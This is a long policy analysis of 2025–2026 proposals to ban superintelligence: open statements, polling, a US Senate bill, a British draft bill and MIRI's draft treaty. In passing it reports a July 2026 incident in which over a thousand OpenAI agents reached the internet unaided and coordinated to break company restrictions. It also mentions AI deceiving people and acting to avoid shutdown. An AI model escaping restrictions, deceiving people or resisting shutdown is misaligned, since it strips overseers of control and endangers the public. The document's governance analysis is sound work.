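The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

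The statement was a single sentence, which probably helped it attract signatures because it gave people little to disagree with. Nate Soares of MIRI signed even though he would have written a different statement.

More than 15,000 people had signed the statement by the evening of the first day. By the end of October, almost 65,000 had signed, including eight Nobel laureates and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's page later showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. Anyone can sign online, so the total is better evidence of public reach than of expert opinion.

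The heads of the leading AI companies are the most important absentees. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, but none of them is among the signatories the institute announced in October 2025.

### How it differs from the letters of 2023

| Appeal | What it asks for | For how long, or by when | Who backed it |
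|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Over 33,700 signatories, including Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | No date | AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement on what AI must never do | By the end of 2026 | Over 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations |
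| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | 71,390 signatories |

The pause letter was the most specific of the four. It named a model and a length of time, so everyone could see that companies didn't comply. Its signature count comes from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause in 2023.

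The extinction statement, also a single sentence, avoided that problem because it called for no particular action. The head of an AI company could sign it and go on building AI. He could hardly sign the October 2025 statement and do so, because it would forbid what several of these companies say they are trying to build. But the 2025 statement has no date and no measurable threshold, so nobody can show that a company has violated it.

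### The red lines call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launched on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. Its possible examples include bans on giving AI control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, deploying AI that passes itself off as human, and releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

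Most of these examples concern what people do with AI, and several apply to systems that already exist. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could support all of them. Employees of AI companies also signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Signing didn't commit them to opposing their employers' main goal. Several prominent Chinese academics and the Chinese AI company Z.ai signed too.

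The call gave governments until the end of 2026 to have an international agreement in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". With less than a month to go, they have no such agreement. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking states to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*), but their declaration is far from a global agreement with enforcement. In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries another year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*).

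The organisers had argued that red lines were feasible because they are the minimum that rival states could agree on. The missed deadline counts against that argument, at least as a prediction of how quickly states would agree. The organisers' best evidence is an earlier agreement between the United States and China not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, which is a much narrower promise than any limit on how capable AI may become.

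### Objections to a ban without details

Ball called the Statement on Superintelligence counterproductive and silly. He mainly objected that a ban would need a law that defines superintelligence, and any workable definition would also cover things people want. He asked his audience to imagine an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences, including AI research, and is better than anyone at law and programming. In 2025 he expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it need not be dangerous.

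The statement's own definition would not cover that system if it stayed weak at other cognitive tasks. But supporters who want to stop well short of superintelligence can't use that definition in a law, because the law would take effect too late. So Ball's worry is fair when applied to the laws that many of them want.

Tegmark answers that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In the debate he also said that the law need not define superintelligence. It could instead list outcomes that society won't accept, such as an AI helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them.

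Ball replied, reasonably, that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. Tegmark had solved the problem of definition by moving the burden of proof to the companies. Ball doubts that they could meet it. Aviation regulators check claims about a plane's parts, such as the metal in a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent claims would be for an AI that can do almost anything. Ball also expects that politicians would expand the regulator's job to cover issues like unemployment, and that established industries would then use it to block competition from AI.

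Even so, Ball accepts that lawsuits can't deal with a disaster that costs more than a company owns, and he expects governments to set safety standards for AI eventually. He wants those standards to grow out of experience over a decade or more. Tegmark thinks that approach worked for cars but would fail for superintelligence, because one mistake could leave no chance to learn from it. They disagree largely about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

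Ball's other objection is that the statement names no body to enforce the ban. He argues that without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that such coordination would create an organisation with essentially unchecked power. Mowshowitz doubts that these are the only two choices. The writer Scott Alexander defends vague statements as a first step, since people can show that they share a goal and work out a plan afterwards. He also asks why the organisation Ball fears would be worse than doing nothing.

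Alexander answers the charge of vagueness but doesn't show that an acceptable plan exists. MIRI's draft agreement and the bills in Congress are later attempts to supply one.

### What the polls measured

The figures released with the statement come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also told respondents that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

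The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI and 57% opposed developing expert-level AI. In a separate question, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support more than one approach.

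The institute's other headline figure, that only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, is weaker. Tegmark concluded from it that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 5% includes only those who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". About 11% more were content to leave development to normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. The 95% also includes everyone who was unsure. A fairer measure is the 16% who accepted development under current conditions, which is still a small share.

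The survey also found more opposition among people who knew more about AI. Of those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already worried about AI were more likely to score high. By contrast, 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development.

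Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and asked them to choose between two policies at a time. The ban would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
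|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

The same ban easily beat no regulation but lost to mandatory standards by 45 points. Yet in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a pollster offers no alternative, which may account for some of the gap. The policies also differed in scope, because the ban would have stopped the next generation of models, while the statement concerned only AI smarter than humans. And the standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. A voter who believes such guardrails would work has no need for a ban, so the result doesn't show what voters would choose if they thought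 the guardrails would fail.

Polls about the speed of AI are more consistent. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, while 19% were satisfied with the pace and 2% wanted it to be faster. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The overall figure hardly changed between the February and September polls, although the swarm incident and AI companies' calls for a slower pace came between them.

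Support for slowing AI also depends on how the question is worded. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% thought AI development was too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine. When the AI Policy Institute asked that year whether people would rather slow AI down or speed it up, 72% wanted to slow it down. Mentioning foreign competition doesn't seem to change the majority's view. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% of voters preferred careful development and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, though careful development is much easier to support than a ban.

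It is harder to tell how much voters care. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September 2026 poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. These questions compare goals for AI policy, so the answers don't show whether anyone would change their vote over AI or how AI ranks against prices or health care. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction may not reflect their own priorities. Voters who do care have no obvious party to turn to. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

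## How a law can say what is forbidden

A criminal law needs a firmer definition of superintelligence than the Statement on Superintelligence, which carries no legal penalties. Developers have to know before a training run whether it is legal, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids. Everyday usage won't settle the definition. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

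Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in Washington and London were proposing to ban superintelligence. Their bills have to define something that nobody has built.

### Performance, power and precursors

A law can define superintelligence as most researchers do, by its performance compared with people. Its drafters must choose which people and how many tasks, and those choices can change by years when an AI would meet the definition. A developer also can't be sure how well a model performs until after training it, so it could commit the crime before knowing it had done so.

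A law can instead forbid AI powerful enough to overcome the people who might stop it. This definition is closer to the reason for a ban, and it excludes AI that is brilliant but harmless. But nobody can test for that power safely. An exercise can show that a model can break into a particular network, but only a real attempt could prove that it can defeat a government. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on its opponent. The same system might overwhelm a small country but fail against a large one, or no longer meet the definition after a government improves its computer security.

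The remaining option is to forbid precursors, meaning the capabilities, resources or research aims that a law treats as steps towards superintelligence. Regulators can look for these today, but most of them are useful. For example, a model that finds security flaws helps network owners as well as attackers. Drafters also have to guess which steps lead to superintelligence.

### The American bill

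Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493. They pointed to the swarm incident of July 2026, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents reached the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if it outran their safeguards. Sanders and Casar present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

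The definition changed between the plan's one-page summary and the introduced bill. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, described AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and does so in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

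The earlier wording would have banned AGI too, because it included "match". The new wording drops that word but still sets a lower bar than the Statement on Superintelligence, since it refers to most cognitive tasks rather than essentially all of them.

The bill also defines superintelligence by its power, as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as one example of disempowerment, but an AI could undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

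A separate provision covers precursors, defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in a critical November 2026 article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six, starting with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The list also includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, whether for a company's internal use or for public release.

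The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by the size of the training run (10^25 FLOP or more) rather than by ability. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and had set clear rules. A later Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to pay for the staff. Stan reports that once the pause ended, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

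People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Its supporters in the industry include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking it seriously but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

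### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence.

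This definition concerns what a system can do, whatever its goals. A perfectly obedient AI would qualify if it were powerful enough, so solving alignment wouldn't make superintelligence legal. Under the draft, a court considering whether a developer was reckless counts only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence, not those meant to manage its risks. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the draft sets no conditions for lifting the ban.

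The draft divides precursors into three groups:

| Precursor | What the draft lists | Rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity designed for AI | Large suppliers must record who uses it, how much and, if they know, for what purpose | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology | Developers must take set precautions against improving these skills, and must not set out to improve them | A fine for missing precautions; life in prison for deliberate improvement |
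| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Nobody may pursue it | Life in prison |

A skill counts only if the AI can use it independently, with people playing a nominal role or just carrying out its directions. A chemistry program that needs a chemist's instructions wouldn't count, even if the chemist used it to make a weapon.

The American bill bans systems that already have a dangerous trait, whereas the British draft mainly bans making AI more dangerous. Under the British draft, a company could keep running a model that was good at hacking, unless the Home Secretary issued an emergency order against it, but could not deliberately train one that was better at it. This avoids outlawing everything already on the market and makes the next generation of models the main target.

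The skill of acquiring money shows how broadly the draft could apply. It includes the ability to obtain funds or run a business well enough to pay for "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". An agent that runs an online shop and pays for its own advertising arguably has this skill already. A firm that set out to make the agent better at its job would then commit an offence that carries a life sentence, and the draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence.

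A company that broke the main ban could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to order the model's weights destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence. The law would apply only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps took place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, probably couldn't avoid the law just by training its models on computers abroad.

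The government did not write this bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time. If it passed, it would take effect three months later.

### Four test cases

The table applies each definition to four systems. The column on power covers both bills, though the British version is easier to meet because it concerns one country rather than humanity.

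| System | Performance (US) | Power (both) | Precursors (US) | Precursors (UK draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best public models of December 2026 | Depends which humans they have to beat | Probably not covered | Banned | Legal to run, but illegal to improve in certain skills |
| A system that automates AI research | Not covered if it does little else | Not covered by itself | Banned | Banned unless a person approves each stage |
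| A program superhuman in one science | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if it helps people design weapons | Mostly legal |
| A large team of agents, each below human level | Depends whether the team is one system | Covered if the team is strong enough | Banned if the team shows a listed trait | Illegal to improve the team's listed skills |

A court might find that today's best public models already exceed human ability in most domains if it read "human" to mean an average person, but it would not if it read the word to mean the best specialist. A sentence in the American bill specifying which comparison applies would remove most of this doubt.

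The power test is also ambiguous, though it seems clearer because no public model could defeat the British armed forces. "Circumvent" is a much weaker verb than "neutralise", so an AI that carried out a damaging cyberattack while evading the police and intelligence services might meet the British definition without defeating anyone. It is also unclear whether the AI would have to overcome all four authorities or just one.

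A system that automates AI research is the most important of the four cases. Scher and colleagues would halt development before such a system exists, but it might not meet either bill's definition of superintelligence. It might do nothing well except AI research, and it might be unable to overpower anyone until it had built something stronger. A ban limited to superintelligence would therefore permit the system that could lead to superintelligence most quickly. This is the best argument for including precursors in a ban, even though including them causes problems elsewhere.

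The British draft is more precise about this case than the American bill. It forbids work intended to let AI carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has that autonomy if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could have AI do nearly all the work and stay within the law if an employee approved each important stage in advance. The draft's definition of an independent skill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its rule on approving research does not, so an employee who approved every proposal without reading it might be enough. Adding the same words to that rule would close the loophole.

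Whether a program that is superhuman in only one science would be legal depends on the science. A program that did only mathematics or astronomy would be legal under almost any reading of either bill. Biology is harder to judge because the American list includes the capacity to help people design biological weapons, and an excellent program for designing proteins might have that capacity even if every user was working on medicines. Under the British draft, the program would probably be legal as long as people directed it, but its developers might still have to take precautions, because the draft also requires rules for abilities that carry over into the forbidden skills. The British approach is better suited to a law about AI escaping human control, but the American approach gives better protection against terrorists, since they could direct the program themselves.

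The large team tests whether a law covers more than individual models. Suppose a company releases an agent that is slightly worse than a competent office worker, and a customer runs a million copies that divide up the work and share what they find. No single copy exceeds human ability, but together they might. The July incident showed that a group can do damage by coordinating. The British draft defines an AI system broadly enough to include such a team, and would require the government to report every year on precursor skills that emerge when capabilities combine. A court could read the American term "system" the same way.

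Even then, it is hard to say who broke the law. The customer assembled the team, perhaps without realizing what it could do, while the company only sold an ordinary agent. The British draft could apply to the company if the company had recklessly helped to develop a superintelligence. But the company would have known it was taking this risk only if it had tested its agent in large groups as well as on its own.

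### Whether the bills outlaw AI that people already use

In Reason, Schlangen argues that the American bill would criminalize present AI for what future AI might do. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill in September that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits, so by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now.

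He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. People could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating AI research, but the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" it, without a qualifier like "greatly".

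The trait of deceiving humans may be broader still. Today's models sometimes lie to users, so on a literal reading this trait alone would cover most of them. Since the bill also forbids possession, anyone who had downloaded such a model would be breaking the law.

The sponsors probably don't intend to outlaw every advanced model. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The charters would also make little sense if every advanced model were illegal, because the department would have nothing to license. Sanders and Casar would have the department supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that they expect companies to remove the forbidden traits and keep the rest of the model.

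That answers Schlangen only if developers can remove the traits. They may be able to remove some, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, by filtering the training data. Hacking ability is much harder to remove on its own because it relies on the same understanding of software that makes a model good at programming. A bill that banned a trait only above some measured level of danger would fit the sponsors' stated aims much better. Schlangen's reading of the precursor list is closer to the bill's current wording than the sponsors' reading is.

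The British draft largely avoids this objection for models already in use, but not for their successors. If a company's work is connected with a material improvement in a listed skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping someone else to do so. A company that trained a better programming assistant would probably also have made it better at hacking, and so would go into court with that presumption against it. It could still defend itself by showing that it had considered the risk and acted as a reasonable company would.

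Schlangen also objects that the American penalties apply to people who act recklessly as well as those who break the law on purpose. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk that a reasonable person would not have taken. There is good reason to penalize it here, because a company whose training run produced a forbidden ability could sincerely deny having intended to create it. A law limited to intentional violations would not cover the risk-taking that most worries supporters of a ban.

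The problem is the combination of a recklessness standard, a vague list and a long prison sentence. An engineer can't sensibly weigh the risk of creating a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence when experts disagree about which traits would. The British draft handles this better, despite its harsher maximum sentence. It directs courts to consider how foreseeable the risk was, what precautions the developer took and whether anyone ignored warnings. It also requires the government to set up a scheme for people to report accidental results without fear of prosecution. People who discover that a model has become far more capable than expected should be encouraged to tell the authorities, but the threat of 20 years in prison could deter them.

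### A permanent ban in one country

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, has argued for an AI agency since at least 2023, when he recommended one to the U.S. Senate. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that people may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until they have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he rejects a permanent, unilateral ban.

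Marcus wrote on 3 September, the day of the announcement, when the full text of the bill was not yet out, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. He was reacting partly to a post on X claiming that the bill would pause all American AI development and ban systems that match human performance. The bill as introduced is narrower. It pauses only training runs above the size limit, and its ban does not cover systems that merely match human performance.

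His complaint about permanence still applies after these changes. Congress could repeal the ban, but that would take a majority, and the bill sets no scientific test that would end it automatically. People who would support a ban only until researchers solve alignment have no assurance that it would end then. The sponsors might answer that a lasting ban is appropriate for any machine able to disempower humanity, even a well-behaved one. That position is coherent, but it goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, and the argument from misalignment alone doesn't support it.

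The bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that ban superintelligence everywhere, but the American ban would not depend on reaching them first. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international deal. If Chinese companies are as close behind as Scher and colleagues estimate, diplomats would have very little time to negotiate.

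A ban that took effect only once other major countries had adopted one would meet this objection, but it would let the United States keep racing while it negotiated. Sanders and Casar chose to have the United States stop first, which might make its diplomats more credible but would also give up some of their bargaining power.

### What useful technology the bills would stop

Critics also object that a ban would prevent valuable innovation. How much it would prevent depends almost entirely on which precursor capabilities the law forbids. A law that forbade only AI able to overthrow governments would prevent little innovation in the near future, because no company sells such AI and few customers need it. A ban on any model that can hack, deceive or speed up AI research would cover much of what the industry makes now, including tools that defend computer networks.

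The American pause would stop large training runs whatever their purpose, so a general model for hospitals would have to wait. Programs for a single science have usually needed far less computing, so the pause would not affect most of them. Medical research could continue with these and with smaller general models, but it would lose whatever the next generation of large models might have contributed.

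The British draft includes sensible protections to limit the damage, but they apply only to the precautions that the Home Secretary sets for developers. Before setting them, the Home Secretary would have to describe the threats they addressed and give evidence that they restricted nothing more than necessary. The burden on each developer would have to be in proportion to the risk of its work, and the government would review its assessment at least every six months. These protections don't limit the ban on deliberately improving a listed skill. That ban would cover a company that trains AI to find flaws in its customers' networks, because the company is deliberately improving the AI's ability to break into them.

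### Banning only recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested something narrower. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" against it in the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support one. The limit he described would last until people had better control of the situation, so it might also suit someone like Marcus, who can accept a pause but not a permanent ban.

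When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is describing AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research, which brings back the dispute over models already in use.

A definition has to separate AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them. At one end, a programmer accepts a model's suggestion for the next line of code. Further along, an agent writes a whole program from a researcher's plan, then also runs the experiments, and eventually chooses them. At the far end, AI systems design and train their successors, and people learn about it afterwards. A ban that started near the assisting end would stop the leading companies' normal work, while one that started at the far end might not apply until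 most of the speed-up had happened.

The British draft's wording would be a reasonable starting point because it forbids AI that sets the direction of research without human approval. Under that rule, today's public models would remain legal as research assistants, and so would a program that was superhuman only in chemistry. A team of mediocre agents would be illegal if it ran its own AI research programme. If the law also required approval to be more than a formality, it would be much narrower than either bill.

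The law would also do less, because developers could still reach superintelligence through human-led research and larger training runs, though probably more slowly, and it would not address hacking or weapons. People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build at any speed would see the law as a first step at most, but it would cover most of the problem for those who mainly fear that AI will improve too quickly for people to study its failures.

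The draft's list of forbidden automated work includes designing training methods, tests and reward systems for AI. Alignment researchers do all of these, so without an exception for alignment research, the ban would also block the plan to have AI do it. But the same training method can make a model both more obedient and more capable, so a company could claim the exception for work that mainly made its model more capable. Casar's bill would need someone with access to the research to judge whether the work mainly improved alignment or capability.

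## A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A national ban binds developers in only one country. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed plan for binding developers everywhere else, a draft agreement of fifteen articles with commentary. They wrote it as an example for governments to adapt and call its numerical limits guesses that need more study.

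The draft defines superintelligence as AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual aim. In practice, the agreement relies on its limits on training, chips and research.

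### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General for a four-year term. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, review training runs and decide which research to restrict. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

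The Council acts only by consensus, and the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. This makes it easier for the two rivals to join, but it also lets either one block a finding that it had broken the rules, or refuse a surprise inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for such inspections, gives members no right to refuse one. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies.

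Other members would have much less say. They could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. A country like India or France would therefore be accepting limits that two other governments could change without its consent.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is delicate. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement, under which it follows the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits international inspectors without being a party to the treaty.

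Members would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would also bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored data centres, where companies could keep running their existing models. The technical body could let developers exceed the training limit for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

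### Why the draft restricts research

Algorithmic progress would weaken the limit on chips as well as the cap on training. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and as methods improved, that limit would have to shrink to give the same protection. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. At the threefold yearly rate of progress, the limit would have to fall to one home computer in about four years, and at the sixfold rate, in two or three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

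They also worry that approaches to AI other than today's neural networks might need so little computing that chip controls would miss them. AI could probably become much more efficient, since people learn from far less data than AI models do.

Chip limits wouldn't stop the research itself, either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, half the number the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

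The restrictions therefore depend mostly on people obeying the law. The draft leaves penalties to each country, and Scher thinks they could include prison. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. Scher calls the estimate speculative. It fits human researchers best, because if an AI can do the research, legal penalties could deter only the people who run it.

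### What researchers could still do

The draft restricts four areas of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model on scattered computers, outside monitored data centres
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The chip rules exist partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The technical body would sort work in all four areas into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research. Governments would have to stop banned research within their borders and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

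Research on particular applications stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. It is less clear about improving the results from an existing model. The commentary counts better algorithms for running models as restricted, but the draft's definition of development methods leaves out prompting (wording the instructions given to a model).

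An earlier version of the rule, *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was much broader, restricting anything that improved the capability or efficiency of frontier models and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The November text covers only methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed. This leaves a lot of ordinary research unrestricted, but someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically" before researchers have done the work.

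This would be hard even for honest and capable officials. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a specific application. A reviewer at the time could easily have approved the research, yet the transformer became the basis of every leading language model. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict.

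One reader of the draft feared that a committee under pressure to loosen the rules would set poor limits and pretend they were good. A team member replied that they didn't yet have good answers about the details. Scher's later paper discusses how to verify compliance with a research ban but leaves open what the ban should cover.

### The nuclear precedent

American law has restricted nuclear research for eighty years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, or "born secret", even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. A government agency decides from day to day what the rule covers, and the draft would have the technical body do the same for AI. A 1951 law also lets the government forbid inventors to publish or even use inventions that affect national security.

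The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after others had published similar information. A ban on publishing or teaching AI methods would raise the same First Amendment question, and a judge might find the danger less obvious than that of a hydrogen bomb.

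AI research would also be harder to contain. Thousands of people in private companies already know how to train large AI models, whereas nuclear secrecy began with a government project that private companies hadn't copied. Using a better training method may take only a few chips, while building a bomb from a design still takes uranium or plutonium. Nuclear secrecy also mostly limits who may learn about the research, and the government's own laboratories went on designing weapons. The AI agreement would stop governments from doing the research too.

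Encryption may be a closer parallel, because it is also software. The United States used arms-export rules to hold back the private development and use of encryption until 1996. Those rules delayed the technology for years, but they didn't last as long as MIRI thinks an AI halt might need to last.

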